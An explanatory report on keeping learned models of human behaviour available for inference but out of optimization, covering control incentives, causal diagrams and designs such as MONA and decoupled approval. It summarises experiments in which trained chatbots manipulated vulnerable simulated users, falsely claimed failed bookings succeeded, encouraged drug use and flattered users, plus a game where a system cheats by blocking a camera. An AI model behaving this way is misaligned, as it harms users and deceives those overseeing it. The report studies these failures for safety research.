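# Using a learned model of people for inference while keeping it out of optimization

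## Two uses of one model of human behavior

Many computer systems that deal with people contain a component that has learned from past behavior to predict what people will do. In a news recommender, it predicts which articles a reader will open. Chatbot training may also use one, to predict which answers people will rate highly. Both are human models, meaning any learned component that predicts what people want, choose, approve or come to believe.

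A model of human behavior has two uses. In inference, a system works backward from what people do or say to what they want. In optimization, it uses predictions of how people will react to search or train for the actions that score highest on some objective. An accurate model includes people's mistakes, which a system can correct for when inferring what they want or exploit when optimizing. This report examines several designs researchers have proposed that try to allow the inference and prevent the exploitation.

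### Reward, policy and planning horizon

Most of the designs use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. At each step the system takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Training runs the policy, records which actions led to more reward, and adjusts the policy to make those actions more likely. Nobody tells the system which action was right. For a news recommender, an action is displaying an article, and the reward might be one point per click. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that recommenders trained this way generally use engagement, such as clicks, as the reward.

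Actions also affect later rewards, so training usually aims at the return, a sum of all rewards from the present onward in which distant rewards count for less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives in 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives in 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, and the survey calls such a system completely myopic. The planning horizon is the number of steps ahead that make a difference. In tasks that end after a set number of steps, the horizon is fixed. Otherwise it depends on the discount factor. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule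 of thumb $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The horizon matters here because the reward from influencing people often comes later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy content but would come to love it after exposure. The first exposure scores −100 but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. A system that counts only the next reward leaves Bob alone. Once the horizon exceeds two steps, converting him earns the highest total reward, although nobody designed the reward to encourage persuasion. A short horizon is only a partial remedy, since the same paper finds that shortening it can create other incentives to influence people.

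### The preference model and the response model

Cognitive scientists distinguish forward models, which predict behavior from a person's beliefs and goals, from inverse models, which infer beliefs and goals from behavior. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, point out that a forward model can be part of an inverse one. Inferring why someone took an action requires predicting how likely that action would be under each candidate goal. Learned forward models can be very accurate. In one study they describe, of human choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, a neural network trained on the full data predicted the choices better than every existing psychological theory.

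A human model has two parts that are worth keeping separate. The preference model covers what a person wants or how they value an outcome, and the response model covers how they will react to what the system does or be changed by it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) separates them. A user's preferences at a given moment assign a value to every item. A choice model gives the probability that the user picks each item from the list on the screen, and a dynamics model describes how the user's internal state, including their preferences, changes after the system shows that list. The choice and dynamics models together make up the response model. Many deployed systems don't separate preference from response. For example, a network trained only to predict clicks combines both into one number.

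### A reader who clicks impulsively at night

Suppose a news recommender has learned that one of its readers clicks impulsively at night. An item is "wanted" if she would be glad, on reflection, to have read it. The first two columns of figures below show the response model. The other two follow from them, assuming a 50% chance that she wants an item before she sees it.

| | Clicks if wanted | Clicks if unwanted | Probability wanted, after a click | Probability wanted, after no click |
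|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Night | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The hour is an example, and any other sign of impulsiveness could replace it. *Ethical behavior in humans and machines* (2020) suggests several signs that a platform could measure, including how quickly users react and comment and how they scroll.

The inference is an application of Bayes' rule. For a click by day,

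$$P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{click}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.86,$$

and with 0.5 in place of 0.1 for the night, the answer drops to about 0.55. A day click says a lot about what she wants and a night click says almost nothing. A recommender with this table can discount the night clicks and serve her better.

A planner, a program that searches for the schedule with the most expected clicks, can use the same table. Say there are ten wanted items, plenty of unwanted ones, and ten slots each by day and by night, with no item shown twice. Showing wanted items at night and unwanted ones by day would bring 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 7 expected clicks. Showing wanted items by day and unwanted ones at night would bring 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.5 = 11, and no other schedule does better. So the planner fills the night slots with items she does not want, and five of the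 eleven expected clicks are her mistakes. If it left those slots empty, it would expect only six clicks, all on wanted items.

This result depends partly on the scarcity of wanted items. If they never ran out, the planner would show them day and night, because 0.6 is greater than 0.5. But at night it would switch to an unwanted item if a click on that item were worth only slightly more than 1.2 times a click on a wanted one, perhaps because it carried a better-paid advertisement. By day, the click would have to be worth more than six times as much. These ratios, 6 and 1.2, are also the factors by which a click multiplies the odds that she wants the item. So the weaker her clicks are as evidence, the smaller the difference in click value needed for the planner to show her things she does not want.

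Planning with a response model can also benefit the person it models. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give every item an enrichment value $u$ and a temptation value $v$, and assume that a user picks the option with the highest $\lambda u + (1-\lambda)v$, where $\lambda$ is the weight she puts on enrichment. If a recommender lists only enriching items, the user will often choose something else that is at hand. One of the three ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. Their recommender maximizes the enrichment of what the user will actually consume, so it has to predict temptation. In simulations and on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, it beat recommenders that ignored temptation.

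A design that never used the response model to choose actions would lose this benefit. This recommender differs from the click planner in its objective, which is only as good as the estimate of enrichment. Anwar and colleagues get that estimate partly from ratings, assuming that people weigh enrichment more when they rate an item than when they choose it.

### Why the model of error cannot simply be deleted

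Removing the night row would keep any planner from using it, but the system would then read every click with the daytime figures. Suppose the system shows the reader celebrity gossip, which she does not want, on ten nights, and she clicks on it on five of those nights. With the correct figures, its probability that she wants gossip ends at about 0.45, close to where it started, but with the daytime figures it ends above 0.99. A recommender that aimed to give her what she wants would then fill her evenings with gossip, just as the click planner did, and further nights of data would make it more certain that she wants gossip.

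*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies this kind of failure in a model where the platform cares only about its users' welfare. The paper compares the platform to a well-meaning party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away. Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the reflective self made all the decisions, longer sessions would mean happier users. When the impulsive self makes some of them, sessions can grow longer while welfare falls, and the platform can't tell from session length alone whether users are better or worse off.

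*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) discusses field evidence from an audit of Facebook in the United States and India. The post-ranking algorithm placed posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users said in surveys that they valued these posts just as much. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show this pattern. The paper's preferred explanation is that people scroll through posts almost automatically but choose friends deliberately, so the post-ranking algorithm learned from behavior that didn't reflect what users value. In a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

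Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much a wrong model of human error harms inference about what people want. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true preferences well enough to check the answer. They built eight kinds of departure from rational planning, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, then inferred each simulated person's reward function, the rule that assigns rewards to outcomes. The usual simplification is to assume that people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often and erring at random. When the simulated person was systematically biased, inference under this assumption could be less accurate than ignoring the behavior and keeping the initial guess. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was still more accurate than the noisily rational one.

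Chan and colleagues also found that biased behavior can reveal more than rational behavior, provided the program models the bias correctly. In their driving example, a rational driver merges in the same way whether or not he cares about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if he cares about speed and stays in lane if he doesn't, so his error reveals his preference. For seven of the eight departures from rationality, there was some setting at which inference worked better than it did for a perfectly rational person. The problems were small and artificial, and the program had the exact bias model, but the results suggest that a system without a model of human error loses information that it could not get from rational behavior.

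### Learning the errors from data

The worry about the second use comes from research on preference learning, which aimed to infer what people want despite their errors. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases because psychology offers no complete list to program in. They treat behavior as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planning algorithm, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. A neural network learned the planning algorithm from simulated people moving about a grid, and the program then used it to infer the rewards. Acting on the inferred rewards obtained on average 89.5% of the possible reward when the network was first trained on some tasks with known rewards, and about 86% when it was not. Assuming noisy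 rationality gave 79.7%, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67%. However, the learned planning algorithm was only approximate. For a simulated person with no biases, the learned versions reached about 87%, while an exact model of planning reached 98.1%. Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed.

Data alone cannot complete this task. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behavior is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planning algorithm. A person who always picks what she values most can act identically to someone with the opposite values who always picks what she values least. Preferring simpler explanations does not help, because these two explanations are about equally simple. In the night-click example, a designer could assume that the reader never errs and just has different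 tastes after dark, and would predict exactly the same clicks. To call the night clicks mistakes, the designer has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, for instance that the reader's reflective judgments have more authority than her late-night ones.

When the learning does succeed, the model describes the situations in which people act against their own interests, and a planner can search that description for ways to exploit them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the purchases that people like the products. In simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, recommenders trained by reinforcement learning shifted users' preferences. Six designs try to keep the human model available for inference while removing the incentive for such exploitation, which researchers call a control incentive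 when the system could raise its score by changing a person.

- Myopic approval rewards each action only with an overseer's immediate rating of it, so that clicks or changes of mind that come later do not reinforce it.
- Decoupled approval collects the overseer's feedback on an action sampled separately from the one carried out, so that an action cannot improve its own rating by tampering with the feedback.
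- Path-specific objectives leave out of the score whatever reward arrives through a change in the person's preferences.
- Some planners choose their actions on the assumption that nothing they do will influence the person.
- Penalties on preference shifts estimate how far a system would move people's preferences from a baseline, the course they would have taken under a reference policy such as random recommendations, and subtract a cost for the difference.
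- Models that only predict people produce forecasts and take no other actions, though a published forecast can itself change what people do.

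## What happens when a system is trained against simulated users

A system can exploit a human model without explicitly planning to. If the human model supplies the reward, training makes highly rated behavior more common, including behavior that takes advantage of people's mistakes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training chatbots on the ratings of simulated users.

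Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety. In three of four settings, another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. In the fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did this, because Llama's ratings were not realistic enough. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely, and doesn't need two replies to the same prompt. The updated chatbot held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

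Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 starting prompts for 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or flight booking.

| Setting | Situation | Sub-environments | Starting prompts | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user wants to do something harmful and tells a chatbot therapist | 12 | 76,800 | 1 |
| Booking-assistance | A user asks for a booking, and the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | 4 | 12,800 | 2 |
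| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful | 8 | 25,600 | 2 |
| Political-questions | A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion | 4 | 12,800 | 1 |

### What the chatbot learned

Before training, the chatbot behaved acceptably except in some action-advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of KTO, the share of harmful conversations rose sharply.

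In therapy-talk conversations, the trained chatbot told a chef with a past heroin overdose that a small dose before a critic's visit was a great idea. When a restaurant's reservation system returned an error, the chatbot told a couple it had booked their anniversary table. In other booking conversations, it suggested that a user's trip might be a bad idea, or carried on as if it had never tried to book. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme, and praised Stalin to a user who asked whether change sometimes requires violence.

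Action-advice contained a response model in the strict sense. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's advice, and the simulation then drew the user's decision at random with a probability based on that estimate. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate later replies higher, so training rewarded the chatbot for persuading them, and it learned to leave out the risks. It told a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine would probably make little difference, and congratulated the patient for skipping it.

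Two of the settings lasted for only one reply, so the chatbot had no later reward to work toward. The harmful reply was the one the user rated highest, so limiting the planning horizon would not have prevented the harm. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, which they attributed to unstable training.

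### Targeting 2% of users

In the first experiments, all the simulated users were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk, where many real people would prefer a hard truth, so they mixed gameable users with others who rated harmful replies poorly. The chatbot could see notes that described the gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

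Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful advice while treating the rest appropriately. In one comparison, two versions of a restaurant owner named Mateo had the same history and sent the same message about his temper. The chatbot suggested that the version with ordinary character traits explore the causes of his anger. It told the version who believed the chatbot's advice was infallible that his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

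A short calculation shows why the notes matter. Let $p$ be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot has seen. Suppose a harmful reply gains $G$ rating points with a gameable user and loses $L$ points with anyone else. It raises the expected rating when

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{G}{L} > \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If the chatbot has no information beyond the fact that 2% of users are gameable, manipulation raises its expected reward only when the gain is more than 49 times the loss. If the notes push $p$ close to 1, almost any gain is enough. In this experiment, inferring the kind of user makes manipulation worthwhile, and the same network learned both to infer and to manipulate.

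The cue can be unrelated to gullibility. In follow-up runs with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the chatbot learned to target people whose notes said they liked red. When there were no notes, it learned to tell the two groups apart by small differences in how they wrote. When the opening messages were also identical, it had to rely on the rest of the conversation and made more mistakes: 75% of conversations with gameable users turned harmful, and so did 20% of those with other users. Williams and colleagues argue in a post about the paper that the number of gameable users in the data probably matters more than their share. If so, a service with hundreds of millions of users could provide enough examples even if gameable users were very rare.

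### Safety data and a judge

As a first remedy, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into every round of training. This helped little, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the 2025 version of the paper, they report that it did lower the chatbot's scores on three public tests, where lower scores are better. Two of the tests measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and the third measures toxic language.

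| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

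On these tests, the chatbot that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original. The one trained with safety data scored much better, although it still encouraged people to harm themselves and others. The test prompts contained none of the cues that triggered the behavior.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

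In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading subtitles. The chatbot trained without the filter invented ticket details, while the one trained with it agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first. The judge was given the failed tool call and told that hiding an error from the user was deceptive, but it still let such replies through. This deception is also harder for a user to detect than a missing reservation.

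The filter failed differently in therapy-talk and political-questions. The judge recognized most of the harmful conversations in both settings, and in therapy-talk it eventually rejected almost all of them, but the chatbot kept getting worse. Williams and colleagues explain in their post that among the conversations the judge allowed, slightly more indulgent replies still got higher ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from that pattern to replies well beyond anything the judge would accept. Removing every harmful example from the data is therefore not enough if, among the examples that remain, replies closer to harmful ones still get higher ratings. In these two settings, the judge would have been more useful for checking replies before they reached users.

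Reading the chatbots' reasoning was only partly informative. Williams and colleagues asked trained chatbots to write out their motives before answering, although the training had not used written reasoning. The chatbots occasionally described exploiting the user's weaknesses, but more often they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. One chatbot, told in its prompt that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, concluded that the doctors were wrong.

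### What simulated users can show

The researchers deliberately made some of the feedback exploitable. They told the simulated gameable users how to rate replies, made the booking tool fail every time, and gave users a good experience after harmful choices. GPT-4o-mini also did most of the scoring for harm. The experiment therefore can't show how often real users would reward such replies, or how often a commercial chatbot would learn to give them. Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that the behavior can emerge in plausible situations.

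The experiment shows that ordinary training can find these strategies when the ratings favor them, even starting from a model trained to avoid them. The researchers also ran the training on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. All the models they used are small and old by 2026 standards, and KTO explores only by random sampling, so we can't infer much from the results about how well a stronger optimizer would do. The 2% result makes the assumption about users easier to accept, because only a few people need to reward harmful replies, as long as something in the conversation identifies them. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

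### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI ran into a milder form of the problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

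The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback can favor agreeable replies and had likely amplified the shift. The memory feature, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, also made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI did not quantify each change's contribution, so the episode is weaker evidence about user feedback than a controlled experiment would be. OpenAI also did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

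As in the experiments, the usual tests missed the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch because the user data was positive. It later promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when the metrics look good.

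In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but not with someone like Bob, who would be satisfied in the long term once he had come to love conspiracy content.

### Simulators as training environments in 2025 and 2026

Williams and colleagues built simulated users to study a failure, but other researchers now use them to train better assistants, as developers of recommender systems have long done. An assistant trained on single replies gets no practice at asking questions or recovering from misunderstandings, and conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect.

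Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, built a simulator that produces private thoughts and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 before each of the user's messages. Its training data came from logs of real conversations with ChatGPT, for which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the users' thoughts and ratings. The researchers then trained a small assistant to maximize the simulator's average rating over a conversation. On a test that checks replies against a list of requirements, the assistant met 41.4% of them, up from 28.8%. Using a separate judge model for the reward gave about the same result, 41.1%, but took more than twice the computation.

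Here the assistant is optimized against a model of people that was obtained by inference. On a separate set of conversations that real people had rated, the training simulator's ratings had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings. That is better than the 0.24 of a model merely told to act as a user, but many replies could still get high ratings from the simulator and low ones from people. More realism would not remove every problem. Naous and colleagues limited the simulator's thoughts to things a user could notice, which makes it more faithful to real users. But a real user could not see the failed booking, so a faithful simulator would reward the lie too. The main results include no test for manipulation or sycophancy, so they don't show whether the assistant learned either.

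Developers have good reason to keep making simulators more lifelike. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained on single replies beat all but one of the assistants trained with simulated users. The researchers had fine-tuned the simulator for that one to be more human-like. Its result is more impressive because the test favored single-reply training. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a way to use a simulator's unspoken thoughts too. The reward comes from completing tasks, but the thoughts go into coaching notes on individual replies. The assistant learns from these notes during training, but chooses its replies based only on the visible conversation.

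Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measured deception directly and trained against it. In one of their tasks, a model playing a seller tries to persuade a simulated buyer to view a house. A language model estimates the buyer's beliefs about the house before and after the conversation, and the score measures how far they have moved from the truth:

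$$\text{belief misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\right)$$

Here $\phi$ lists the true features of the house as zeros and ones, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's $n$ messages, and the double bars denote the sum of the errors over all features. If the house has no garage and four messages raise the buyer's belief that it has one from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is 0.1. Across four tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with human judgments of deception, higher than four alternative measures.

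On a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary instruction-trained Llama model scored 0.49 for deception in the house task. A model of the same size trained with a penalty on belief misalignment scored 0.11, but it also scored lower on task success, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Training for task success alone left deception at 0.44, close to the untrained model's 0.42. That training didn't improve task success either, so the result is weak evidence about what a successful persuader would learn.

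The penalty puts a model of the buyer's beliefs into the optimization to protect the buyer. To compute the penalty, Abdulhai and colleagues needed a list of the true facts about the house. A developer would not have such a list for most real conversations.

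## What keeping a human model out of optimization can mean

The house seller that Abdulhai and colleagues trained became more honest because a model of the buyer's beliefs entered its training score. So keeping a human model out of optimization can't mean banning every score that depends on one. Someone who says that a system does not turn its model of people against them may be making any of three claims:

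- The system has no knowledge of how people respond to what it does.
- It has the knowledge but no incentive to use it on them.
- It has no harmful effect on them.

### Knowledge, incentive and harm

A recommender has no information about its readers on its first day. If it is rewarded for clicks, it already has an incentive to encourage impulsive ones, and it may do harm by accident, for instance by showing gossip every night to someone who can't resist it.

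Another recommender might have a detailed model of how its readers respond but earn the same reward whatever they do. It would have no incentive to influence them but could still do so. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, a recommender will change opinions whichever post it chooses.

Someone can also know how people will respond, and have an incentive to influence them, without harming them. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer may know exactly how students will respond and has a reason to influence whether they attend, but getting them to attend does them no harm.

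Most of the designs target a system's incentive to tamper with its feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that whether a system tampers depends on both its capability and its incentives. A system that behaves well only because it lacks the skill to tamper may therefore start when it becomes more capable.

### The control incentive

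*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the incentive exactly, using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, rewards and other variables. An arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second, and an arrow from a variable into a decision means the system has that variable's value when it decides. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a reward.

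A system has a control incentive over a variable $X$ if changing $X$ is a means of scoring higher. To make this precise, Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *incentives from a causal perspective*, imagine two copies of the system's decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts in every other way. Let $U$ be the total reward, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward if $X$ took the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while everything else followed from the actual decision. The system has a control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is a $d$ for which

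$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o],$$

where $o$ is what the system observes before deciding. The inequality means that some of the effect of the decision on the reward passes through $X$.

The diagram can be used to rule out an incentive without calculating these expectations. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows a control incentive over $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a reward. Without such a path, either the decision can't change $X$ or changing $X$ can't affect the reward. In the lecture example, attendance is on such a path. Student illness affects attendance, but it isn't on such a path because the lecturer's decision doesn't affect it.

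The test is more informative when there is no path, because then there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path means only that an incentive is possible, and whether it exists depends on the numbers. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that a formal definition of intention has the same graphical criteria, so the system can cause an outcome off the path as a side effect but not intentionally. According to *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, the researchers renamed their concept "instrumental control incentive" to make clear that it does not cover side effects.

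### The night-click recommender as a diagram

For the reader who clicks impulsively at night, the decision is the schedule of items and the reward is the number of clicks. One arrow runs directly from the schedule to clicks. What she wants also has an arrow to clicks, since she is more likely to click on items she wants. Another path runs from the schedule through temptation to clicks. The system infers what she wants from her past clicks, and an information arrow runs from that estimate to the schedule.

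The click planner's best schedule, with the unwanted items at night, yields 11 expected clicks. If temptation took the value it has under the opposite schedule, she would click on the unwanted items at the daytime rate, and the planner's schedule would yield 10 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.1 = 7. The other four clicks come from the schedule's effect on temptation, so the planner has a control incentive over temptation.

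A designer can cut this path by rewarding the planner for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the daytime figures, rather than for actual clicks. Temptation still leads to actual clicks, but those no longer affect the reward. The night figures are still used for inference.

Both schedules now score 7, so the planner neither gains nor loses by saving the unwanted items for the night. That schedule still causes five mistaken clicks on average, compared with one for the opposite schedule. A tiny bonus for showing wanted items by day, added for some unrelated reason, would be enough to make the planner choose the worse schedule. Armstrong and Gorman make the general point that rewards of this kind often permit bad policies and remove only part of the incentive toward them.

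In the version that Everitt, Carey and colleagues draw, the variable on the path is the user's opinions. A recommender might show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. Their remedy is also to reward predicted clicks, but the predictions come from a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. That model must not absorb the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict clicks on each post as if that post were the only one offered. The commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post objects that learning from one post per user would leave little usable data and might make the recommendations much worse.

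### The argument for separation

The case for keeping a human model while blocking its misuse can be set out in five steps:

1. Optimization uses any route to reward that it can find.
2. A response model reveals routes that run through human error.
3. Inferring what people want requires that model.
4. Designers can remove those routes from the objective without removing the model.
5. Therefore a system can safely keep the model.

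The chatbot experiments and the night-click example support the first three steps, at least in simple settings. Some researchers dispute step 3 and would rather build systems with no human models at all. But all six designs depend on step 4, and even if step 4 holds, step 5 needs further support.

#### Can designers remove the routes?

A designer can satisfy step 4 in a diagram by erasing an arrow, but in a working system the learned components also have to behave as if the arrow were gone. Armstrong and Gorman show how they might not, using the example of a mobile game that matches new players with opponents. A newcomer who loses to an expert with a flashy, expensive mace comes to overrate the mace and buys it. To remove the incentive to arrange such matches, the designer scores each match by the purchases the player would make if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

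However, watching the expert also teaches the newcomer how to use a mace. The new skill and the new ranking always appear together in the data, which include no purchases by players with only the skill, so either one could explain the purchases perfectly. The remedy would work if the system attributed the purchases to the ranking, but if it attributed them to the skill, holding the ranking fixed would change nothing and the system would keep matching newcomers with mace-wielding experts.

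Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, acknowledge that beyond a single time step, experiments can't in general determine how much of an action's effect on the reward passes through a person's preferences. To determine this, a designer needs a simulator or additional assumptions.

A learned score can also restore a route that was removed. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's reward is the critic's score, so no path runs from its action through the state of the world to its reward, and the single-decision test shows no control incentive over the world. Yet the actor behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward. An overseer whose approval depends on observed results could act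 as the critic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied *MONA*, which combines myopic optimization with approval, and found that strategies for cheating over several steps can reappear when approval depends on outcomes.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested learned approval in a small grid game where the system can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. The system cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary reinforcement learning. With exact approval, it did not cheat and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval model, it also did not cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study. A system that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval prevents cheating.

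#### Would the model then be safe to keep?

Even a perfect cut removes only a control incentive, and the claim in step 5 goes further. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that removing the incentive is safe only if the person's preferences are "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at those preferences are unlikely to harm them. In their simulated recommender, preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random.

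Side effects can be systematic, too. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant scored only by his initial preferences would urge him to become one, and he would come to hate it. Changing his preferences does not raise the assistant's score, so it has no control incentive over them, but every optimal policy changes them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues therefore use a broader definition, in which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would if the system did nothing.

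Step 5 also assumes that the objective is the only source of the system's behavior. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn that their method removes the reward for multi-step cheating but can't guarantee that the system won't cheat, because a model may have picked up the tendency elsewhere in training. The learning procedure may also reinforce a route that the designer's objective leaves out. The graphical test gives only a yes or no for each variable, so it can't show whether a remaining incentive is weak or strong.

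### What each design leaves in and takes out

Most of the designs still optimize some part of a human model. MONA rewards a system for an overseer's approval of each action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that the system still has an incentive to control that approval, but no longer has one to control later states and rewards. It can still gain approval by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well.

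| Design | What the system still optimizes | What the design takes out |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic approval | The overseer's rating of the current action, including any mistakes in it | Later rewards and ratings |
| Decoupled approval | The overseer's rating of a separately sampled action | The effect of the action carried out on its own rating |
| Path-specific objectives | Reward calculated with the person's preferences held at their starting point or a baseline | Reward that arrives through a change in those preferences |
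| Planners that assume they have no influence | Any goal the designer sets, using predictions of what people will do | The planner's own effect on people's decisions |
| Penalties on preference shifts | The ordinary reward minus a cost for the estimated shift | Nothing, but the cost can outweigh the gain from shifting preferences |
| Models that only predict | The accuracy of forecasts, using the whole human model | Every action other than making a forecast |

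Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that decoupled approval and rewarding clicks predicted by a frozen preference model are both special cases of their own approach. In each case, the designer replaces a "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, with a value that the current action cannot affect.

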